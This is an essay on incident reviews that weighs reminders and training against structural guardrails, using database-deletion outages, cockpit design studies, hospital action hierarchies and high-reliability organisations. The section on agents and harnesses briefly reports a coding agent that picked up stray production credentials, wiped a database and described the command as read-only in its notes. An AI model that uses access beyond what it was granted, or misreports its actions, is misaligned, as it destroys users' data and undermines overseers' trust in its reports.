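# Guardrails versus exhortation in incident review, for people and AI agents

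## Incident reviews and the remedies they can order

An incident review is a structured inquiry that an organisation holds after an accident, an outage or a near miss to establish what happened and decide what to change, in order to prevent a recurrence or reduce its harm. Software engineers usually call it a postmortem, and hospitals often call it a root cause analysis. The changes a review orders are called corrective actions. Some ask people to take more care, through a reminder, a warning or a refresher course. Others alter equipment, software or permissions so that carelessness does less damage. Safety engineers have argued for decades about how much to expect from each kind. The argument now applies to AI too, because companies give AI systems access to databases, email and computer networks, and much of the safety guidance those systems receive consists of written instructions to be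 careful.

### Who holds a review, and what it produces

Aviation has the most formal arrangement. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where an accident happened runs the investigation, and the countries of registry, operation, design and manufacture may each send a representative. According to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an explainer from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, a preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final report, if possible, within 12 months. Investigators aim only to prevent further accidents and do not apportion blame or liability.

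In American health care, the organisation where the harm occurred conducts the inquiry, under rules set by the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals and other providers. The home-care edition of its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) gives a provider 45 business days after learning of a death or severe injury in its care to finish an analysis and a plan. The plan must include the job title of whoever will carry out the changes, a date, and a way of measuring whether the changes worked. At least one action must rank as intermediate or stronger on the action hierarchy, a scale that grades remedies by how little they depend on human attention and memory.

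Software companies mostly decide for themselves when to hold a review. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, lists the usual triggers: any data loss, user-visible downtime beyond a set threshold, an engineer having to step in, a slow recovery, or a failure of monitoring to raise the alarm. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* uses a looser test of whether the outcome surprised the people involved.

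The written review has three main parts: a timeline of who did what, when, and what they could see at the time; an account of the contributing causes that made each step possible; and a list of corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, drew on thousands of reviews at Google and named lack of follow-up on corrective actions as the most common shortcoming. Engineers closed urgent actions faster on average, but among the actions still open, second-priority ones were almost as old as the lowest-priority ones.

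The wording of an action also matters. One of their examples of a poor action is to make sure an engineer checks a database's layout before updating it, which nobody can ever mark as done. They replace it with an automated check that runs before every such change, which somebody can finish building.

### A delete command on the wrong database

One accident will serve as a running example. An engineer wants to clear out a test copy of a company's database. One window on the screen is connected to the test copy, and another is connected to the production database, which holds the live data used to serve customers. The engineer types the delete command into the wrong window and deletes the customers' records.

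In 2010, a configuration error pointed GitHub's automated tests at the production database, according to the company's *Today's Outage*. The tests always began by destroying the database and creating a new one, so they destroyed the production data. At the University of Cambridge, staff rehearsing a disaster recovery restored the previous night's backup onto the live server instead of a test server and lost that day's data. The university wrote in *Data loss incident* (2019) that its processes should have made the mistake impossible.

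The closest match is a 2016 incident at the Government Digital Service, which runs shared technology for UK departments. On 3 June, someone there ran a program for deleting development environments on the production environment. According to *Incident Report* (2016), the platform was down for 46 minutes and every application on it was deleted, though all were tests and demonstrations. The deletion started at 1.30pm, the first automatic health check failed at 1.37, and the deletion finished at 1.46. The main contributing cause was that the page for deleting production looked identical to the page for deleting a development environment, and team members often had several such pages open in neighbouring browser tabs.

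On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair the link between the main database and its standby, and began deleting the main database's data after mistaking it for the standby. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes had already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) traces two chains of causes by repeatedly asking "why". The first leads from the deletion back to a troll who had reported a GitLab employee for abuse, which triggered an account removal that helped overload the database. The second starts from the slow recovery. The regular backups did not exist because the backup program was the wrong version and failed every time. A mail server rejected the emails that should have warned the staff, and nobody had the job of testing the backups. GitLab recovered from a copy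 that an engineer had happened to make six hours earlier, and lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects and 700 new user accounts.

A review of the running example could order any of these remedies, and most real reviews order several at once.

| Remedy | What it does | What still depends on care |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Tells engineers to check which database they are connected to | Everything |
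| Retraining | Teaches the procedure again | Nearly everything, if the engineer already knew the procedure |
| Second-person check | A colleague reads the command before it runs | The colleague's attention |
| Typed confirmation | The tool waits until the engineer types the database's name | Reading the prompt instead of answering from habit |
| Separate credentials | The everyday login cannot delete anything in production | Keeping the stronger login out of routine work |
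| Delayed deletion | The system hides the data at once and erases it days later | Noticing the loss in time |
| Backups stored apart | A copy survives where the same login cannot reach it | Testing that the copies exist and work |

The reminder is an exhortation, meaning a corrective action that works only if someone remembers it and chooses to be careful. Separate credentials are a guardrail, meaning a feature of the system that prevents, catches or limits an error without relying on the care of whoever makes it. To tell the two apart, suppose that the engineer makes exactly the same mistake next year, with the same confidence. Dan Milstein, an engineer, put this assumption as a joke: "Let's plan for a future where we're all as stupid as we are today." If the only remedy was the reminder, the data are lost, whereas separate credentials make the command fail.

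That line comes from the workbook version of Google's *Postmortem Culture*, which compares two reviews of one real accident. Google's maintenance software had treated an empty list of machines as "no filter" and erased the disks of an entire class of servers worldwide. The deliberately bad review offers a single preventive action, to "make humans less error-prone". The good one includes an action to prevent any single operation from reaching servers across certain boundaries. A similar accident happened three years later, and Google credits the actions from the original review with dramatically shrinking its blast radius, the amount of damage one error can do before something stops it. Google gives no figures for the reduction, so this evidence is encouraging but only anecdotal.

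Many remedies fall between the two definitions, and small design details determine which one they are closer to. An "Are you sure?" confirmation box does little to stop the engineer in the example, who is already sure. If the tool instead requires the database's name, the engineer will type the name of the test copy and the tool will refuse, unless it displays the right name just above the box for copying. A check by a second person helps only if that person checks the right thing. In April 2022, Atlassian, a workplace software company, deleted 883 customer sites with a script that had passed peer review (Atlassian, 2022). The reviewers had checked which function the script called, but not whether its list of identifiers referred to whole sites or to the one outdated app the company meant to remove. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

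Guardrails also differ in where they act. Amazon chose prevention after a developer mistakenly ran a maintenance process on live data on Christmas Eve 2012, disrupting its load-balancing service for almost a day. A few developers had held standing access to that data, and AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) describes replacing it with a fresh approval each time. Atlassian put delay first, and its November progress update describes a forthcoming delay on site deletions and a cut in the number of services able to delete anything. GitLab considered blocking dangerous commands but decided to concentrate on recovery and on making it obvious which machine an engineer is using. It reasoned that a safer delete command guards against one slip but not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. However, Google Cloud's *Conduct thorough postmortems*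 warns that complicated fixes for problems unlikely to recur can themselves make a system less stable.

Here, "guardrail" has its broad engineering sense, which includes permissions, delays and backups as well as filters. People who work on AI often use the word more narrowly, to mean a filter that screens a chatbot's input or output for forbidden content.

### Blameless review

In the running example, the computer's log records what the engineer typed and when, but not that the two windows looked alike or what the engineer believed while typing. Only the engineer can supply those details, and an engineer who expects punishment has good reason to keep quiet.

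John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, made this argument to software engineers in a 2012 post that he later republished on his site, Kitchen Soap (2013). When a company punishes or shames an engineer after an outage, the other engineers learn to say less. Managers then know less about how the work gets done, hazards stay hidden, and the next outage becomes more likely. His alternative was the blameless review, in which reviewers ask why an action made sense at the time instead of whom to punish. Engineers give a full account of what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of retribution, and then help design the remedy.

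Google cited the post in its 2016 book and traced the idea to health care and aviation, where mistakes can kill. Engineers who had never worked at either company learned the practice from the book and its later workbook.

Danish aviation offers some evidence that fear discourages people from reporting incidents. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to slides from the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007). Parliament changed the law in 2001 to make reporting confidential, non-punitive and mandatory, and two years later a Danish paper for ICAO noted a clear improvement in reporting. Because the law made all three changes at once, the improvement cannot be attributed to removing punishment alone. The safety researchers Dekker and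 Laursen found that other systems that moved to confidential reporting all saw large increases in reports. More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, but they can give reviews facts they would otherwise lack.

Accepting blame can cut an inquiry short, just as punishment can. Etsy (2016) gives a case, adapted from real notes, in which an engineer apologised for a nine-minute outage and told colleagues he just hadn't been paying attention. They were ready to write down "engineer error", but the facilitator asked him to walk through his steps, and he put the page of test results on the big screen. He had read the number of failed tests as zero when it was eight. The font was small and italic with slashed zeros, and most people in the room misread the number too. The team decided to change the display.

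Blamelessness and structural remedies are separate ideas, though they are easy to confuse because Allspaw and Google argue for both. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, a practitioner's blog post, describes teams that accuse nobody, record the cause as "human error" and resolve to take more care next time. Such a review is blameless, but its only remedy is exhortation. A company could also do the reverse by dismissing the engineer who deleted the database and removing everyone else's power to delete it. Some managers object to blamelessness because they fear it weakens accountability, but they could still want separate credentials.

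Etsy and Google do not quite agree on what a blameless review is for. Etsy's guide puts learning before fixing and warns against simply hunting for remedies, while Google's workbook calls a review with no corrective actions ineffective. The two positions are closer than they sound, because talking about the unreadable eight produced the fix. Still, a team that follows Etsy's advice may reasonably finish a review with a better understanding and nothing to build.

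### Agents, system prompts and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, lets it carry out a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a window for typed commands), a database or email. The model writes a request to run a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model writes its next request, often for many rounds. Every tool call passes through the harness, so the harness can refuse one. Before the task begins, the harness gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing written instructions. An instruction in the system prompt never to delete production data is an exhortation, since it works only if the model follows it. A harness that rejects delete commands, or that has no production password, is a guardrail.

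An agent can cause much the same database accident. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a coding agent that picked up production credentials from a stray file on a developer's computer and wiped a database. The agent's notes in the session transcript described the command as read-only. This is a software vendor's blog post, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

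## The case for changing the system instead of asking for care

Psychologists and safety engineers developed the case for guardrails by studying people in cockpits, factories and hospitals, decades before language models had access to databases. They claim that reviewers who ask for more care have usually misunderstood how the error happened. This claim is stronger for some kinds of error than for others, so reviewers need to know which kind they are dealing with to judge how well it applies.

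### The person approach and the system approach

The best-known statement of the position is *Human error* (Reason, 2000), written for doctors by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Human error* contrasts two approaches. Managers who take the person approach attribute unsafe acts to mental failings such as forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation. They respond with frightening posters, extra procedures, retraining, discipline and threats of litigation. Managers who take the system approach expect errors even in the best organisations. They look for the conditions that provoked the error and ask why the defences failed to stop it. Reason wrote that we cannot change the human condition, but "we can change the conditions under which ...".

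In the running example, the person approach leads to a talk with the engineer about concentration, while the system approach leads reviewers to ask why the two databases looked the same on the screen and why an everyday login could erase customers' records.

Reason granted that the person approach has its attractions. People do choose between safe and unsafe ways of working, blaming someone is more satisfying than blaming an institution, and managers have an interest in separating an individual's error from the institution's responsibility. He had two main objections. The first was that it is often the best people who make the worst mistakes, so disciplining or replacing one engineer doesn't stop the next one from making the same error. The second was that mishaps fall into recurring patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. The second objection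 matters more to a review, since reviewers can find a pattern and remove its cause. The National Academies' *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of an American report on patient safety, likewise argues that blame leaves the contributing factors in place, so the error is likely to recur.

Reason also cited a 1997 article on aircraft maintenance that put the share of blameless quality lapses at about 90%. Because that figure measures only blame, it may include lapses that better training would have prevented.

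In his Swiss cheese model, a hazardous system has several layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained operators and procedures. Each layer has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in many layers briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people working directly with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers built in earlier, often without noticing. In GitLab's 2017 accident, the active failure was the mistaken deletion. The latent conditions were the broken backups and undelivered warnings, which were already there when the engineer started work.

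Active failures are hard to predict in detail, but an organisation can look for latent conditions before anything goes wrong. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes and argued that putting up defences and draining the swamp is better than swatting them one by one. However, he wrote that safety researchers know more about what causes accidents than about how best to avoid them. His list of things to improve also included the individual, along with the team, the task, the workplace and the institution.

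### Why advice to take care misses a slip

The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* gives students Reason's 1990 definition of an error as a planned sequence of activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. A person may have a good plan but do something else, or may carry out a bad plan perfectly. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls the first kind of error slips and lapses, and the second kind mistakes. It classes deliberate departures from a rule separately as violations. HSE's *Accident Aetiology*, a training outline, matches each kind to a remedy.

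| Kind of failure | What happens | A version with the database | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The intention is right but the action is wrong | The engineer means to type in the test window and types in the other one | Better design |
| Lapse | The person forgets a step | The engineer forgets to disconnect from production after an earlier job | Better design |
| Mistake | The action matches the intention, but the intention is wrong | The engineer thinks the production database is a disused copy | Training |
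| Violation | The person knowingly departs from a rule, usually to get the job done | The engineer skips the second-person check because the colleague is at lunch | Finding out the motive |

Advice works by changing what people decide to do. Before a slip, the engineer has already made the right decision, which is to delete the test copy and leave production alone, so a reminder to be careful with production doesn't change what the engineer intends. It could still help by prompting a second look, but only if the engineer remembers it at the right moment, and nothing marks that moment as special. An engineer who has deleted the test copy fifty times will feel no different on the fifty-first. HSE points out that slips and lapses are common in well-practised work, where people do not need to concentrate on what they are doing.

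People often notice a slip once they have made it. The GitLab engineer noticed almost at once, but too late. Noticing helps only if the system leaves enough time between the action and the harm, and engineers can design systems to allow more time.

A former manager and safety adviser in the process industries argued bluntly against exhortation in *Nuclear Engineering International*, a trade magazine. In the files of the chemical company ICI, he had found a report from the late 1920s in which a safety officer reported discovering that most accidents were due to human failing, and concluded that the company must persuade people to take more care. Companies had been doing this ever since, and still published figures attributing 50% to 90% of accidents to human failing. He thought the figures were useless rather than false. Every accident involves human error if one counts the designers and managers,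 and the phrase "human error" lumps together failures that need different remedies. It also tempts managers to tell someone to be more careful, although "no one is deliberately careless".

In one of his examples, the Sellafield nuclear site leaked radioactive material into the sea, causing a scandal in 1984. Two official reports blamed an operating error, which had sent unsuitable material to the sea discharge tanks. The operators should have been able to pump it back, but the two-inch return pipe shared a stretch of the ten-inch sea pipe, where the returning liquid moved so slowly that solids settled out. Later discharges washed them into the sea. He writes that neither report mentioned this design fault, which a systematic study of the design would have caught. Better training might have prevented the operating error, but the recovery route still would not have worked.

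Advocates of changing the system still leave a good deal of room for training. The same writer accepted that training in safe behaviour can substantially reduce some accidents, such as those caused by people who leave off protective clothing, use the wrong tool or leave junk for others to trip over. People mostly choose whether to do these things, so persuasion can influence them. HSE likewise recommends reducing violations partly by explaining the reasons for rules and making the rules workable. It calls training based on good procedures the key to avoiding mistakes, but lists relying on training to deal with slips and lapses as a common pitfall.

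HSE warns that some errors are hard to categorize, and the running example is one of them. Typing in the wrong window resembles pressing the wrong button, which HSE counts as a slip, but the engineer also held a false belief about which database the window controlled. Whichever category applies, a course on how to delete databases would not have helped, because the engineer already knew how.

Some brain researchers also argue from biology. *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review of the field, describes several mechanisms by which the brain takes its own errors into account at different stages of processing. It concludes that errors are part of normal brain function and that systems should be built to tolerate them. The review gives good reason to expect errors from healthy, attentive people, but it doesn't show which remedy reduces those errors most, so it supports only part of the case.

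### Wheels and flaps

The classic evidence comes from military aviation. Pilots of several American aircraft, including the B-17 bomber, often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the wing flaps. In 1943 the Army Air Forces asked Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at Wright Field, to find out why. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) reports that Chapanis saw at once that the wheel and flap controls sat side by side and were identical switches or nearly identical levers. He also found that copilots of the C-47 transport, where the two controls were apart and worked differently, never made the error.

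As a quick wartime fix, mechanics fitted a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control. Crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels by mistake. After the war, both shapes became standard worldwide.

Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, describes the pilots as exceptionally well trained, so it is hard to see what another warning would have added. The comparison with the C-47 is the most persuasive part, because pilots in the same service made the error in one cockpit and not in another. The record is the weak point, because Roscoe wrote largely from memory and correspondence half a century later and gives no counts of errors before or after the change. Walsh says only that the fix virtually eliminated the confusion.

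Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who worked at the same laboratory after the war, collected errors more systematically. They gathered accounts of 460 errors in using aircraft controls. According to Walsh, they concluded that practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, sometimes made such errors, and that better-designed and better-placed controls could substantially reduce them. In a companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), they analysed 270 errors in reading instruments. They asked pilots to describe, anonymously and in detail, one error they had made or watched someone else make.

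The most common single error was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, which made up 13% of the accounts. Altimeters then had several pointers, and pilots had to combine their readings. Another 17% were reversals, in which the pilot read an instrument as the opposite of what it showed and made the problem worse. Forgetting to check an instrument accounted for about 4%. Pilots of every experience level made these errors, and Fitts and Jones thought proper design should eliminate most of them.

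The study gives no error rates, because pilots chose which errors to report and nobody counted how many times they had read an altimeter correctly. It can show that experienced pilots make these errors, but not that they make them as often as novices. The claim about redesign was also a forecast, and Fitts and Jones added that most of the redesign would have to wait for much more research.

Some of that research had already begun. In a chapter of Fitts's *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (1947), the psychologist Joseph Weitz reported experiments with a mock-up of cockpit levers. A red and a green light showed which lever to pull, depending on their arrangement, and pulling the wrong one turned the lights off for two seconds. After eight trials, Weitz moved the levers for some groups but not others. When all the handles looked alike, moving them led to significantly fewer correct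 responses and more errors, and the group never became as accurate as the one whose levers had stayed put. When each handle had its own shape and colour, which moved with its function, moving the levers had no statistically significant effect.

Unlike the wartime story, these comparisons were controlled, but they measured performance on a laboratory task rather than accidents. Weitz also ran a version in which a screen hid the levers and people had to find them by touch. In this version too, moving the levers considerably reduced the number of correct responses, and the coded handles showed no apparent advantage on that measure. A redesign that helps in one setting can evidently do little in another.

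Some people at the time saw redesign and training as compatible. An undated newspaper story, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, covers an Air Force study in which half of all reported errors involved operating the wrong control. Confusing flaps and wheels alone accounted for one error in eight. Robert Garrett, a senior accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, concluded from the study that cockpits should be standardised and pilots trained more.

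The identical-looking deletion pages at the Government Digital Service are a close parallel in software. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) makes a more general comparison by applying the pilot-error classification to errors by drivers and computer users. Control errors in cars and on computers were very similar, but the scheme for instrument-reading errors applied less well.

### Slogans and mechanisms

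W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to manufacturers, drew up 14 points for managers. In the tenth, as worded in the University of Cambridge's *Deming's 14 points*, he told them to eliminate slogans, exhortations and targets calling for zero defects or higher productivity from workers. He argued that most causes of poor quality lie in the system, beyond the workers' control, and that exhortation sets workers and managers against each other.

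The second argument, which follows from the first, is that exhortation does harm as well as failing to help. This is a stronger claim than Reason's. If a badly adjusted machine produces most of the defects, its operator cannot deliver the perfect work called for on a poster and will take the poster as an accusation. Hunter, in *Eliminate Slogans, Exhortations and Targets*, adds that a slogan lets managers say they care about quality without having to demonstrate it. But the argument depends on the system causing most of the defects. The share of failures that workers could prevent by trying harder must differ between workplaces, and Deming's tenth point is a principle for managers, with no measurement attached.

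Amazon has a maxim to the same effect, that good intentions don't work but mechanisms do. The reasoning is that the people involved in a failure nearly always meant well beforehand, so asking them to mean well again changes nothing. A mechanism here is a tool or routine that gives the right result when people pay ordinary attention. The case-by-case approvals that Amazon introduced after its 2012 outage fit this description. The maxim is weak evidence that the approach works, but it does show that engineers who may never have read Reason or Deming have adopted the idea as a working rule.

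### The action hierarchy

Reviewers need something more specific than a general preference for changing the system, because most remedies fall between a reminder and a physical barrier. The National Center for Patient Safety at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, therefore developed the action hierarchy, a ranking of remedies. The National Patient Safety Foundation included the ranking in *RCA2*, its 2015 guidelines for hospital reviews, now published by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI). The name stands for "root cause analyses and actions", and the second A was added because analysis alone doesn't prevent incidents.

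The ranking has three tiers. CMPA's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, a copy distributed by a Canadian doctors' association, gives an example for every category.

Stronger actions change the building, the equipment or the process. A hospital can replace the revolving doors at its main entrance with powered or swinging ones, so that fewer patients fall. It can buy tubing whose connectors will not fit the wrong device. This is a forcing function, a design that makes the wrong action impossible or stops the task until a condition is met. The hospital can also standardise on one model of medication pump, remove unnecessary steps from a procedure, or test blood glucose meters with users before choosing one. Tangible involvement by senior leaders, such as paying for equipment and making sure wards have enough staff, also belongs to this tier.

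Intermediate actions make the right behaviour easier or add another chance to catch an error. Examples include computer alerts when two drugs interact, extra staff at busy times, a quiet room for programming pumps, a checklist before surgery, separate storage for look-alike medicines, and simulator training in patient handovers with periodic refreshers.

Weaker actions are double checks, warning labels and alarms, new policies or memoranda, and ordinary training. For example, a policy might instruct staff to remember to check intravenous sites every two hours, and training might demonstrate how to use difficult equipment. A stronger action would be to look for equipment that is easier to use.

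The principle of relying as little as possible on memory explains some fine distinctions in how actions are ranked. Having a second nurse review a dose calculation is a weaker action, while having two nurses calculate the dose independently is an intermediate one. This is presumably because a reviewer can approve a wrong answer without checking it properly, but two nurses working separately would have to make the same mistake for it to go unnoticed. The principle explains the ranking of leadership involvement less well, since a director's involvement lasts only as long as the director keeps it up.

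Applying the tiers to the remedies for the deleted database takes some judgement, because the categories were written with hospitals in mind.

| Remedy | Tier | Closest category | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Weaker | Memorandum or warning | Little, as long as it remains a reminder |
| Retraining | Weaker | Training | Up, if engineers rehearse in a simulated system and repeat the exercise |
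| Second-person check | Weaker | Double check | Up, if the colleague works out the right target independently |
| Typed confirmation | Intermediate | Software modification | Up, if the engineer must supply the name from the original request; down, if the tool displays it for copying |
| Separate credentials | Stronger | Forcing function | Down, if engineers stay logged in with the stronger account |
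| Delayed deletion | Intermediate | Software modification | Up, if an automatic alarm reports the missing data during the delay |
| Backups stored apart | Intermediate | Redundancy | Down, if nobody tests them |

Giving the production window a different colour would count as eliminating a look-alike, which is an intermediate remedy. The wheel and wedge that Chapanis put on the controls would also count as intermediate, at least until they became standard equipment. By Roscoe's account they ended the problem, so an intermediate remedy can apparently be enough for a particular error. Whether the higher tiers prevent more harm overall is a separate question for research.

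The hierarchy's sponsors allow weaker actions. The Joint Commission's *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016) calls for a better remedy for each root cause, but accepts weaker ones as stopgaps until that remedy is in place. It also says that training and policy changes are often necessary to establish proficiency and expectations, but considers them unlikely to bring lasting improvement on their own.

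IHI's RCA2 bars review teams from using their inquiry to address anyone's performance, because it treats individual performance as a symptom of larger problems in the system. Reason's position was less strict. He wanted organisations to agree on where the line falls between blameless and blameworthy acts, which assumes that some acts are blameworthy.

### How Google erased its own disks

Google changed its system after a disk-erasure accident in which it is hard to say who should have been more careful. Google keeps racks of servers, which it calls satellites, in other companies' data centres to relay traffic and hold copies of data close to users. When it retires a rack, an automated process first overwrites every disk so that nobody can recover the contents.

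In this case the process erased the disks of one rack as intended, but a later step failed, so staff ran it again to find out why. The program first requested a list of the active machines in the rack. None were left, so the list was empty. The program then passed that list to the next step as a filter on the set of all satellite machines. Because of the bug, that step treated the empty list as no filter, and within minutes the process had erased the disks of every satellite machine.

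Few users noticed, because their connections went straight to Google's own data centres, which had enough spare capacity to handle the load. The service was slightly slower during the two days of reinstallation. The spare capacity was also a guardrail, and it was in place before any review.

Running a failed job again is ordinary practice, and the people who did it had no sign that the second run would differ from the first. Because nobody knew about the bug, a reminder to be careful could not have specified what to watch for. Google spent several weeks auditing the automation and adding sanity checks, which test whether a request is plausible before the program carries it out. It wanted to make the process idempotent, meaning that a second run does no more than the first. Google also identified weak rate limits, which should have capped how many machines the process could take out of service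 at once. One action in its model review is an alert for when more than a set percentage of machines disappears.

In a similar incident three years later, some satellites stopped serving traffic and users again saw slower responses. Google credits the earlier actions with slowing that incident and limiting its spread.

The case proves that a structural remedy can help years later, in an incident its designers did not foresee in detail, and that it can be worth having even if it does not prevent recurrence. The case cannot show how much of the improvement came from the checks, because the second incident was only similar to the first and much else at Google may have changed in three years. It also cannot show that the checks worked better than a reminder, since no comparable team received only a reminder. Google chose the case to teach engineers how to write reviews, so it was unlikely to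 choose one in which the remedy had made no difference.

### The argument in steps

Together, these sources support an argument with seven premises. The cockpit studies and Google's case do not settle the premises marked "open".

1. People who know a task and want to do it well still make slips and lapses.
2. They do not decide to make them, so advice and training, which work through people's decisions and knowledge, do little to reduce them. (Open: how little?)
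3. The same conditions provoke similar errors in different people, so reviewers can find conditions worth changing.
4. Changing those conditions, or adding a barrier, reduces harm by more than advice does. (Open.)
5. The change goes on working after people have forgotten the accident, while advice fades. (Open.)
6. The change does not create new hazards, or tempt people to work around it, to an extent that cancels the benefit. (Open.)
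7. People will repeat the task often enough for even a rare lapse to matter. (Open: this depends on the task.)

Therefore, a review should change the system first, and use exhortation as a stopgap or a supplement.

The first and third premises have the best support, which comes from the pilots' reports and the contrast between the B-17 and the C-47. Much of the disagreement concerns the second, which as stated covers only slips and lapses. Even those who favor changing the system recommend training to prevent mistakes and persuasion to prevent violations. The argument therefore applies less to a workplace where most accidents come from ignorance or cut corners.

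Defenders of changing the system reply that a barrier works regardless of the type of error. Separate credentials block the deletion whether the engineer typed in the wrong window, misunderstood which database was in use or skipped a check to save time. This argument is weakest for violations, because an engineer willing to break one rule may also be willing to borrow a login with more access.

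## The case for vigilance, training and accountability

People have to maintain guardrails. Engineers decide who gets the login with more access, test the backups and notice when a colleague has found a way round these safeguards. Defenders of vigilance build on this, arguing that an organisation can make people more careful through training, shared habits and consequences, and that careful people catch dangers for which nobody has designed a barrier. Few of them think it is enough to tell staff to be careful.

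### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads faster than operators can respond. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked instead for organisations that seemed bound to fail but hardly ever did. They called organisations that run hazardous operations for long periods with few serious accidents "high-reliability organisations". In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts lists the first three the group studied: the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California.

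The carriers were the hardest to explain, because jets take off and land on one short, moving deck, among fuel, running engines and live bombs, and many of the crew are about twenty years old. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported that almost the entire crew changes every forty months or so. Although the ship is formally a steep military hierarchy, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt flying on seeing a danger, without asking anyone first. Officers might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right.

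Landing on an aircraft carrier depends on cables that catch a hook on the aircraft's tail. Four engines control the cables, and sailors set each one by hand for the weight and speed of every incoming aircraft. Too heavy a setting can tear out the hook, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings and speak up if they hear something unexpected. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Experienced sailors thought there had been perhaps six or seven serious errors across the fleet in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated an error rate of about one in a million.

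That rate counts only the errors that nobody caught. The Navy kept no record of wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so the rate doesn't measure how often individual sailors made mistakes. If the listeners caught many errors, the sailors were no more dependable than the engineer who deleted the wrong database, and the ship was safe because a dozen people had a chance to notice each mistake.

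Air traffic controllers worked in calmer conditions. They changed jobs less often and followed fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart, that deliberately err on the side of safety. Their vigilance matters, but these wide margins give a controller who overlooks something some time to correct it.

The best evidence for training comes from an aircraft carrier whose crew didn't get enough of it. The Navy cut two weeks from the ship's preparation to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They managed, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. More surprisingly, the researchers came to think that constant crew turnover helped, because newcomers kept questioning the routines and everyone was always teaching or learning. A settled crew might have grown complacent.

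### Five habits of attention

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who joined the Berkeley group early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe, a management researcher, turned these observations into five habits that other organisations could adopt. In a team that runs databases, they might look like this:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff treat a small oddity, such as a backup report that never arrives, as a possible sign of something worse.
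- **Reluctance to simplify.** Engineers distrust their first explanation of a slow server and look for others.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** Managers know what engineers are actually doing tonight, which may not be what the procedure describes.
- **Commitment to resilience.** The team practises restoring lost data, because it expects to lose some.
- **Deference to expertise.** During an outage, the person who knows the database best makes the decisions, whatever their rank.

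A team with these habits would have had a good chance of discovering GitLab's broken backups before anyone needed them. Finding a barrier that has stopped working without anyone noticing is probably the most important thing vigilance can do that a barrier can't.

The habits are demanding, though. University of Michigan Business School's *Managing the Unexpected* describes a constant "struggle for alertness", and Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of the same ideas on the Finnish transport agency's site, acknowledges that chronic worry is hard to sustain. In February 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced underneath a Japanese training ship off Hawaii and sank it, killing nine people. According to APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety newsletter, two crew members did not question their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required it. The newsletter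 concludes that a culture of high reliability became one of low reliability within hours.

### What else kept the carriers safe

Some of what the Berkeley group admired was equipment and layout. The four engines stood in separate compartments with separate teams, so one confused team could not set them all wrongly. Only a mistake in the control tower could do that, and the Navy had put further independent checks there. Nuclear plants like Diablo Canyon also have interlocks, devices that block a step until conditions are safe. Roberts includes redundancy among the early findings, alongside continuous training, but maintains that redundancy and technology alone do not explain the record. She may be right, but the case studies can't settle it because all three organisations had both the habits and the equipment.

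Roberts also acknowledges that most researchers choose organisations they already believe to be reliable and then look for what those organisations do. Organisations with poor records might have the same habits, but researchers who choose cases this way would not find out.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, writes in *Safety-III* (2026) that organisations which followed high-reliability principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Her evidence is selective, since she picked cases that ended in disaster. Her distinction between reliability and safety is more useful. A gun that always fires is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Likewise, a team can reliably carry out a dangerous routine.

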